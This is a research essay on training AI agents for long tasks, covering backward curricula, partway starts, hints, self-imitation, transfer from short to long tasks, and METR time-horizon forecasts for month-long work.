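Imitation and mid-training are meant to improve the model before it attempts the task. Partway starts and hints make the attempt easier, and the model still learns through reinforcement. On a maths problem, a partway start and a hint are nearly the same, because the text so far is all there is to restore. They differ for an agent writing a program, because a partway start restores a computer that already contains the half-finished program, while a hint is only a description of what somebody else did.

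### Learning the last step first

Salimans and Chen's agent learned Montezuma's Revenge from one recording by starting near its end and moving the start earlier. This is a backward curriculum. In robotics, *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used the same idea, training robots first from positions near the goal and then from more distant ones. With a demonstration, the procedure is:

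1. Restore the environment to a point just before the end of the demonstration.
2. Let the model make attempts from there, and train it on the results.
3. When the pass rate reaches a threshold, move the start a little earlier. The pass rate drops, because the model now faces an unfamiliar stretch.
4. Train until the pass rate recovers, then move the start again.
5. Stop when the model succeeds from the original start.

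The threshold for moving a starting point varies. For simulated robots, *DiscoDemo* (2026) moves a starting point when nine of the last ten attempts from it succeed. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) requires an unbroken run of successes.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a backward curriculum reduces the search so much. If a task has n steps, each with success rate p, an attempt at the whole task normally succeeds at a rate of pⁿ. The curriculum replaces this single search with n searches, each with a success rate close to p.

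Suppose a task has ten stages, and the untrained model gets each right one time in five. The whole task then succeeds about once in 9.8 million attempts. Suppose also that practice raises a stage's success rate from 20% to 95%. Each time the start moves back, the model faces one new stage at 20%, followed by stages it has already practised:

| Stages left | Attempts per success without practice | Pass rate when the curriculum gets there | Attempts per success at that point |
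|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 16% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 12.6% | 7.9 |

Finding one success from each of the ten starting points takes about 64 attempts in total. Training needs many more, but even 500 attempts per starting point add up to only 5,000. With twenty stages, finding one success from each starting point takes 170 attempts, while a single unaided success takes 95 trillion.

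The number of attempts more than doubles because the practised stages still fail sometimes. If practice makes them 99% reliable, going from ten stages to twenty raises the number of attempts from 52 to 110, which is close to linear. A very long task still needs very reliable stages. With forty stages, and the practised ones 95% reliable, the pass rate from the original start is only 2.7% when the curriculum first reaches it.

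The example also assumes that the model initially succeeds at every stage 20% of the time. If one stage needs an insight that the model has once in a million attempts, the starting point can't move past that stage. A developer can sometimes choose a starting point inside the difficult stage, but that doesn't help if the difficulty is a single idea.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the saving can be this large by constructing a case in which ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the answer, while training from parts of a correct solution needs only a polynomial number. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much a typical task gains.

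### Where imitation fails and a backward curriculum works

Amani and colleagues also built a task to distinguish the methods. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. It may choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must show whether the number of 1s is odd or even so far, counting both the input and its free choices. A random answer in the right format is correct about once in 65,536 attempts.

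In one experiment, researchers gave a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, 1,024 worked examples. It learned only the format from imitating them, and under ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards it never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. The researchers' own method shows the model part of a correct answer, revealing more when it fails and less when it succeeds. With this method, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 training iterations.

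The way the starting point moves also matters. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already applied backward curricula to language models, with starting points at the line breaks of a worked solution. Amani and colleagues tested a version that spreads practice evenly over all the starting points. After more than 16,000 iterations, it had reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1.

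A partway start adds little when the model can already find successes by itself. On ordinary mathematics, Amani and colleagues found no benefit from partway starts for models already tuned to follow instructions, or for models that had seen most of the problem types in pre-training.

### Agents that start near the end

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the backward curriculum to language-model agents. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and their tasks came from ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The starting point moved three steps earlier whenever the agent's success rate reached 60% on ALFWorld or 78% on WebShop.

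The method also credits the early and late parts of an attempt separately. From each start, the agent tries eight short sequences of actions, then tries twice to finish the task from each distinct point it reaches. A sequence gets credit if it leads to a point from which the agent often finishes. The two attempts from the same point are compared with each other, so the actions before that point don't get undeserved credit for a good ending.

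Once the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning, a forward phase starts. The agent explores from the original start for longer and longer stretches, and practises finishing from wherever it ends up. This teaches it to handle situations that don't appear in the demonstration.

The final test gives the agent no help:

| Benchmark and model size | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Du and colleagues' full method |
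|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 4.1% | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 14.8% | 77.6% | 96.1% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 5.2% | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 7.8% | 66.1% | 82.6% |

So the model keeps the skill without the demonstration. On WebShop, the smaller model reached 68.8% with the backward curriculum alone and 74.7% when the forward phase was added. The backward curriculum alone provides about half of the gain over GRPO, and the separate credit accounts for what remains after the forward phase. The comparison is imperfect because Du and colleagues took the GRPO results from earlier work.

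But every model in this experiment started with a usable pass rate, and training with GRPO alone produced plenty of successes. The experiment shows that partway starts can improve training that already works, which is easier than supplying a first success.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, found a smaller improvement when they ran both kinds of training themselves. On AppWorld, the simulated collection of everyday applications, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 5.8% of ordinary test attempts before training, 43.1% after GRPO and 47.2% after training with partway starts. On the harder test set, it reached 20.9% with GRPO and 22.3% with partway starts. Partway starts also used about 21% less chip time, because the model had to generate less of each attempt.

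Kim and colleagues tested each model several times but did not repeat the training, so chance could explain the smaller differences. Pu and colleagues had reached 79.5% on the ordinary AppWorld test without demonstrations. They used a larger model and different settings, so the studies aren't directly comparable, but 43.1% was clearly not the limit for plain reinforcement learning.

On a test of tool use, Kim and colleagues compared several ways to move the starting point within a task. The best one recorded the results from each starting point and favoured starting points likely to produce both successes and failures. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 38.0% to 60.7%, compared with 52.0% for GRPO. More closely spaced starting points didn't reliably help by themselves.

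### Hints for problems the model had never solved

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *POPE*, using a method called privileged on-policy exploration. They chose 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings as hints.

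The table gives results without hints, on the training problems and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Pass rate on the hard problems | At least one success in 16 attempts | Pass rate on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
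| Imitation of openings, each followed by the model's own successful ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did surprisingly well on problems that the model had never solved. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.57%, the average before training, produces 128 straight failures nearly half the time, so ordinary training could still find some successes and build on them. Hints barely raised the average pass rate further, but they made more of the problems solvable for the model.

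Hints helped far more when Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy problems to the training set. Ordinary reinforcement learning then reached 2.2% on the hard problems, while training with hints reached 14.0%. This matters because developers usually train on large mixtures of tasks.

Qu and colleagues think practice with a hint helps the model even when the hint is gone because the model often goes back over the hint while it reasons, and so practises steps close to the beginning of the problem. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to any part of the hint, and it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them.

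Hints don't always work this well. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a much tighter limit on length, starting some attempts from partial solutions helped less than the checkpoint reward did.

### What imitation costs

The POPE results also show that imitation can damage abilities a model already has. Training on full human solutions cut the model's AIME pass rate from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in style, since people write short, polished solutions while the model normally reasons at length, checking its work and backtracking. After imitation followed by reinforcement learning, the model still did not solve noticeably more of the hard problems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

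Imitation can cause problems even when the demonstrations come from the model itself. Setlur and colleagues trained models on their own rare successes before reinforcement learning, and the models' attempts became much less varied. The pass rate rose at first, but after about 100 updates the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was falling. They expect that a much larger set of successes would prevent this but take more resources.

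Another problem is that a demonstration only shows what to do in the situations the demonstrator reached, and the agent soon makes a mistake and ends up in a different one. After Liu and colleagues trained KLong on recorded paper replications, its attempts averaged 733 turns, up from 115. An agent that copies each turn correctly 99% of the time has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of completing 733 turns without departing from the demonstration. Many departures are harmless, but the recording doesn't show how to recover from the others unless the demonstrator made and fixed similar mistakes.

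Imitation nevertheless gave KLong most of its gain on PaperBench. Several differences could explain why imitation succeeded there and failed in POPE. KLong learned from thousands of long records produced by another language model that worked in a similar way, after broad training in coding, mathematics and search. After all its training, KLong scored higher than the model it had imitated, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8 of the 20 papers, though its average was lower.

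### Reusing the model's own successes

If nobody has recorded a success, the model's own lucky attempts can serve as demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses each success for an update or two and then throws it away. SPEAR, the method introduced in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2026), stores attempts that scored better than expected and trains on them again later, an approach called self-imitation.

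A model trained to imitate its own successes may fixate on the first ones, which may be clumsy. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* describes SPEAR, which tries to avoid this by giving old successes little weight at first and adding a reward for using tools, so that the agent tries many things. As training goes on, the tool-use reward shrinks and the old successes count for more. SPEAR improved on GRPO's success rates by up to 16.1% on ALFWorld and 20.7% on WebShop. Self-imitation makes better use of rare successes, but it can't produce the first one because the agent has nothing to imitate until it succeeds.

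Setlur and colleagues instead made partway starts from a model's successes. They took 1,000 mathematics problems on which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut every solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model then practised both finishing these partial solutions and solving the original problems from the start.

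On the original problems, the method's final accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative, imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The method reached that alternative's accuracy with half the computing, even counting the search for the initial solutions. On competition problems outside the training set, it beat the alternatives by more than ten percentage points.

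Setlur and colleagues also trained some models only on partial solutions, and these still improved on the full problems. The improvement took longer when the model saw only the last part of each problem. The model also did not have to follow the demonstrated approach. On one problem, about 90% of its answers at first used a theorem that appeared in many of the partial solutions. During training it shifted from that theorem towards another it had originally used in fewer than 2% of answers.

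This makes a rare success more useful. For the forty-part program with a success rate of one in 7,500, the first success takes about 60,000 agent-hours. With ordinary training, the next success takes about as many again, at least until the pass rate rises. With partway starts, one success supplies a saved state after each of the forty parts, and every later attempt can begin from one of them. The first success may also come from another model. Setlur and colleagues found that solutions by a Qwen model worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own.

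### Where month-long demonstrations could come from

The longest demonstrations in these experiments come from Liu and colleagues' paper replications, which take around 12 hours, while a month of full-time work is about 160 hours. Month-long work leaves records, but most are incomplete.

Code repositories are the most promising source of partway starts. A repository's history stores the project after each change, so a developer can restore the code from a day or a month before a release and let an agent continue. The history leaves out most of what happened between changes, such as failed experiments, reading and conversations. This makes it a poor demonstration to imitate, but partway starts need only the intermediate states. The developer still needs a test for the finished version and has to stop the agent from looking up the rest of the history. The agent also gets no record of why earlier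 programmers made their choices, whereas Kim and colleagues' agents could see every previous action and its result.

Companies also have emails, drafts and task lists that cover months of office work. These records show more of the reasoning, but they are private, are scattered across many systems, and leave out decisions that people made in conversation. Restoring a project's earlier state from them is much harder than checking out an old version of a program.

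A developer could instead pay experts to record their work. At $100 an hour, a month of work costs $16,000, and a varied training set would need many months. The developer can get more from each recording by starting the agent partway through the task than by training it to imitate the expert. If the developer saves the state once an hour, one month supplies 160 starting points, and the agent can make any number of attempts from each.

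Successful runs by earlier models are easier to collect. Liu and colleagues automated nearly the whole process for KLong. One agent gathered papers from three large AI conferences, and another wrote a marking scheme from each paper and its official code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to replicate the papers without access to that code, and the researchers kept the records that passed checks on quality and score. Logs from a project such as the Bun translation could provide much longer demonstrations, but Sumner corrected the agents throughout, so the agents' logs contain only part of what made the project succeed.

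There are no demonstrations of tasks that nobody has done, such as solving an unsolved Erdős problem or running an experiment that would settle an open scientific question. Demonstrations can help with these tasks only if skill learned on solved problems carries over to them.

### Which tasks can restart in the middle

A demonstration supplies partway starts only if the developer can restore the environment to a point in the middle of the task. Du and colleagues list this requirement and the need for successful demonstrations as limitations of their method. Kim and colleagues reset the environment and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen point. This works if the environment responds the same way every time, and it is fast if the actions run quickly. Repeating half of a 12-hour paper replication could take hours because the agent's experiments would run again, so saving a copy of the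 whole machine would usually be better.

Saved copies work for code in a container (an isolated set of files and software), copies of websites, and simulators. *DiscoDemo*, for example, runs about 100 copies of its robot simulator for each of 20 demonstrations. Saved copies are harder to use with a live website, because the developer doesn't control its data and can't undo a purchase.

Nobody can return a cell culture to an earlier state. Technicians can sometimes prepare many samples to the same stage, but every attempt uses up material, and the samples are never exactly alike. A financial market can't be restored either. A developer can replay old prices, but they won't respond to the agent's trades as they would in a real market.

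Imitation and hints don't require a restart, so they can still be used for such tasks. An agent could read the notebook of a successful experiment before it tries something similar. That might raise its pass rate, but it would still have to run the whole experiment and wait for the result.

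## Does practice on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones?

Demonstrations and partway starts both depend on somebody having finished the long task at least once. A developer would need neither if a model trained on tasks of a few hours began to succeed at tasks of a few days, without any reward on the longer tasks. Rare success on long tasks would then matter much less.

### How small gains compound

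Practice on short tasks could help with long ones because, as in the forty-part program, small gains in the reliability of each part multiply.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the pass-rate formula around to find how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never repairs an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

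H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 98% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 34-step task. At 99%, it has the same chance on a 69-step task, and at 99.5%, on a 138-step task. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length. On a test of single steps, the last of these improvements would raise the score by only half a percentage point, so progress would seem to have almost stopped.

The gain from making fewer errors is multiplied when a model also gets better at repairing them. A model that gets 95% of steps right and repairs half its errors has an effective error rate of 2.5%, so it can take 27 steps before its chance of success falls below 50%. If it halves both its error rate and the share of errors it fails to repair, it can take 110. Fewer errors also shorten the work itself. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run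 of eighty.

These calculations assume that a step is no harder late in a long task than it is at the beginning.

### Carrying out a plan that the model is given

Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any failure is one of execution.

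Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But without room to reason before answering, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a fully correct run within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones could already do each step. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant p was wrong for these models.

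To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no drop. When some were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning to mean that a model whose context contains its own mistakes becomes more likely to make another. One possible reason is that models are pre-trained to continue a text in the same way it began, and a text full of errors probably continues with errors.

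Earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of thinking models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Qwen3's thinking versions were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling a model to check its previous answers at every turn worked less well. This helped Gemma 3, a family of non-thinking models, at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply.

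Thinking models could also do far more steps in one turn. The table shows the largest number of additions each model could do with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate per step this implies if errors are independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

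GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would both score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, but one can complete a task five times as long as the other can. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

The results support the compounding argument for simple, repetitive work. They are weaker evidence that practice on short tasks was enough, because the experiment doesn't show how long the tasks in GPT-5's training were. Adding numbers also leaves out most of what goes wrong in real projects. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

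### School problems in chains

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a model on chains of short problems and measured how far the skill carried over. They built the chains from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, by using the answer to one problem as a number in the next. In one chain, the model works out what Weng earned for babysitting. Ten times that amount is the price of a wallet Betty wants to buy, and the amount she still needs becomes the number of pages in James's letters. The model earned a reward only if the last answer was right.

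The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the staged version, it trained for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The first three kinds of training in the table each used as much compute as the full staged version.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
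| Random mix of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Stages up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Stages up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Practice on single problems barely carried over to chains of them. A model that solved 86.8% of single problems would have solved 65% of chains of three if its errors were independent, but it solved 21%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require an additional skill, such as keeping track of earlier results, which single problems don't teach. Consistent with this, the model's score on chains of two rose from 42% of its single-problem score before training to 68% after the full staged training, while its single-problem score hardly changed.

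Practice on short chains carried over to longer ones. After training on chains of up to three, the model more than doubled its success rate on chains of four and five. On chains of six and seven it reached about 3%, which just meets the minimum for training given by several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. On chains of eight it reached 0.3%. The skill therefore extended to chains about twice as long as any the model had practised, but the pass rate was far below what the compounding formula predicts.

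The full staged training also helped on problems that were not chained together. On the AIME 2024 competition, the pass rate rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. The gain from staged training is fewer than two extra problems out of 30. The pass rate on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but results on geometry fell slightly.

Motwani and colleagues argue that these were new abilities. Earlier research had suggested that reinforcement learning only makes a model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally, so the untrained model catches up if it gets enough attempts. Here, the untrained model did catch up with the model trained on single problems. But on chains of six, seven and eight problems, the model with staged training still solved clearly more chains than the untrained model when both had 128 attempts at each chain.

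This doesn't prove that the original model could never have solved them. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem would fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time. The difference hardly matters to a developer, since finding such a rare success on a long task would take too much compute.

### Where transfer stops in agent tasks

In an agent's task, unlike in a chain of word problems, the agent's actions change what it sees next. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on sequences of operations on data tables, such as sorting and filtering. At each step, the model saw every table produced so far and had to choose the right next operation from two options. It learned by imitating correct actions, so the experiment concerns transfer after imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

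| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4 operations | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tasks of 4 operations | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tasks as long as the test | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Accumulated errors don't explain the collapse. Even with a correct state restored before every decision, the model trained on four operations chose correctly only 50% of the time in the later part of the 16-operation tasks, no better than chance. The choices were the same kind as before, but the model had more tables in view than it had seen in training.

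When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next operation, the same model completed 18 of the 20 longest tasks. A real agent wouldn't have this help, because deciding what to hide requires knowing the right action. With a simpler rule that showed only the two newest tables, the model succeeded at most 4 times in 20. Larger models may need less help. A model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of the 20 longest tasks with nothing hidden and no special training.

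The 27-billion-parameter model had more trouble in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at new tasks of that length but 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the only cause. With longer tasks added to its training, the model chose the reference action more often but completed fewer tasks overall, 27 of 90 attempts instead of 46.

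*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from reinforcement learning. The study built tasks with identical rules that differed only in the number of actions required. Models trained on shortened versions did better on the longer ones than models trained without the shortening. The shortening methods included combining several actions into one and splitting the task into subgoals, according to Nie and colleagues. Because the rules never changed, the study tested the most favourable case for transfer.

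The length of practice also affects how long an agent keeps trying. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, agents that learned from the shortest records of command-line work gave up too early. Those that learned from the longest records kept going on hard repairs, but they also kept "correcting" scripts that already worked and sometimes broke them, so agents must learn when to stop too. On one simple task, the agents trained on the longest records succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, while agents trained on records half as long succeeded in 5 of 8.

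General training has not removed the effect of length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) tested models from 2025 on tasks for an agent with a simulated body. As the tasks got longer, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% to 7%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 96% to 4%.

Developers who need long runs therefore tend to train on shorter tasks until the model can sometimes succeed at the next length, then train at that length too. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose limit was raised during training to 75 rounds of tool use. Early in training, the agent had lost its way in long attempts and spent most of them on useless actions, so short attempts used less compute and it learned more from them. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the limit automatically and stops raising it when longer attempts no longer help. Liu and colleagues also raised KLong's limit in stages,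 from two hours to six. This approach still requires long attempts eventually, but by then the model succeeds often enough to learn from them.

### What Amodei's remark shows

In the Dwarkesh Podcast piece that discusses grindability (how easily a developer can copy and repeat a task), Patel says AI companies are betting that models that practise on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn a general skill of making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. He doubts that transfer will be strong enough for this to work.

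Patel bases part of his case on an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei was explaining why models get worse when they work with a lot of text, and said that if a developer trains a model at a short context length and serves it at a long one, "maybe you get these degradations". Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones, but adds that he may be reading too much into it.

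The remark is weak evidence. Amodei was talking about the amount of text in the model's context, which is different from the length of a task. An agent can work for days within a short context if it regularly summarises what it has done, and a model can read a very long document to answer a question that takes a minute. He also said "maybe" and gave no measurements.

There is better evidence for a narrower point, that a limit on length during training can teach a model to stop early, because only attempts that finish within the limit earn a reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens for a search agent. Under the lower limit, many attempts ran out of tokens, and the agent then began to write less and use its tools much less. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks helped little on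 unfamiliar tasks with long contexts, and sometimes made the model worse.

However, a model can reduce this problem by summarising its work as it goes. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason for a while, write a short summary, discard the rest and continue from the summary. Training used at most 16,000 tokens per problem, but the model kept improving up to 512,000 tokens, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 40% to nearly 70%. Earlier methods had usually stopped improving at three or four times the training length. The summaries help because no single stretch of reasoning is longer than those the model practised. In mathematics, a paragraph or two can hold the important results so far. An agent halfway through a software project has far more to keep track of, though much of it is saved in the code.

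### Choosing the plan

Patel's larger doubt, which doesn't depend on context length, is how practice on office tasks could prepare an agent to build a business from scratch as well as Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, did. Building a business takes longer than office work, and it also requires the agent to decide what to do.

If q is the probability that an agent picks a workable plan, and the plan has n steps, the pass rate becomes

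P = q × pⁿ

Better execution can raise the pass rate to at most q, the chance that the agent picks a plan that would work. When the plan is obvious, as in translating a program file by file, q is close to 1 and nearly all the difficulty is in carrying out every step correctly, which is the pⁿ term. If only one plan in a hundred would work and the agent can't tell which, even perfect execution gives a pass rate of 1%.

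Most of the evidence for transfer concerns pⁿ, the chance of carrying out all n steps correctly, because the tasks required little planning. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan, Motwani and colleagues listed the problems in order, and Nie and colleagues offered the right action as one of two choices. The AIME results also look more like better execution than better planning, even though competition problems don't come divided into steps. Motwani and colleagues found that the problems their model had newly learned to solve needed longer chains of calculation, with fewer values to keep track of at once, than those the original model could already solve.

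An agent can make up for a low q by trying several plans. If each has a 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty will work. The agent needs a quick and reliable sign that a plan is failing, and the judgement to act on it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' research tests often lacked that judgement. Short tasks can teach the habit of testing an idea and dropping it if it fails, at least where the test takes minutes. But a new shop may take a year to fail, and by then the money for a second attempt may be gone.

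Patel calls it an open empirical question whether training on checkable tasks will generalise that far. The rise in METR's time horizons doesn't answer this, because METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not the length of the tasks it trained on. A direct test would train a model only on tasks of up to a day, then count its successes on week-long tasks chosen in advance, including some where the agent has to work out the plan itself.

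## What can be said about timing?

METR's test set contains no task longer than 30 hours, so any estimate of when agents will be able to complete month-long tasks has to come from extending a curve. The estimate depends heavily on which curve one extends.

### A forecast from one number

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes the simplest curve. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then falls with length in the way a radioactive material decays. If H is the agent's 50% time horizon, the success rate on a task of length T is

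success rate = 0.5^(T/H)

This model is the formula P = pⁿ, with each stretch of length H counted as one step that succeeds half the time. Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers the difference from 0.32 to be within the noise.

In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. A month-long task of 160 hours is 13.3 times that long, so Opus 4.6 would complete one about once in 10,300 attempts. With a horizon of 24 hours, the success rate would be about 1%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a rate of 2–3%, which would require a horizon of 28 to 32 hours. On this model of success rates, the horizon would need little more than one doubling for month-long tasks to go from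 almost never succeeding to succeeding often enough to train on.

METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies METR's three rates to a 12-hour horizon in March 2026.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Month-long task reaches 1% | Month-long task reaches 50% |
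|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | October 2026 | March 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | June 2026 | February 2027 |

By this reckoning, the best models passed 1% during 2026. METR's tests can't confirm it, because they include nothing that long.

The forecast also covers only self-contained software tasks. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If these horizons also double every 131 days, they are about two years behind.

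### Other curves through the same data

On METR's older test set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27. The constant-failure model would have predicted 93 minutes for the 80% horizon, so Opus 4.5 failed short tasks much more often than the model allows. METR's own curve, the logistic in the logarithm of task length, can fit both numbers if its slope β is

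β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

For a task 13.3 times as long as the 50% horizon, it then gives

1 / (1 + 13.3^0.585) ≈ 18%

This is about 1,900 times the success rate of the constant-failure model, for the same ratio of task length to horizon.

Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. It can be written as 0.5^((T/H)^k). The failure rate is constant when k is 1. When k is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hours is more likely to survive the next. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. This finding persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He notes that k is around 0.6 for most models.

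| Curve | Success on a 160-hour task, 12-hour horizon | Success on a 160-hour task, 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3.8% | 11% |
| Logistic, fitted to Opus 4.5 | 18% | 25% |

The available results don't show which is right. The Weibull fitted better for seven of the 14 language models in Hamilton's comparison, and the logistic fitted better for the other seven. On a set of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves gave similar horizons. The curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon, where most of the data are, and diverge far beyond it.

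The flattest curve, with a slope of 0.585, can't be right at every distance, though. It implies that a model with a horizon of just under four minutes would complete 1% of month-long tasks. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, and it would be very surprising if GPT-4 could finish one in a hundred month-long software projects.

The flat slope comes largely from failures on very easy tasks. To show this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. For 160-hour tasks, the change lowers the predicted success rate from about 18% to about 6%. The forecast for month-long projects therefore depends partly on occasional failures at five-minute tasks, which shouldn't affect it.

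The horizon is also uncertain. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. With that horizon, the constant-failure model gives one success in 5 million attempts at a month-long task instead of one in 10,300. The lengths of the long tasks are mostly guesses, since METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

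Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. There may be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the 30 hours that the tasks cover.

### What an average hides

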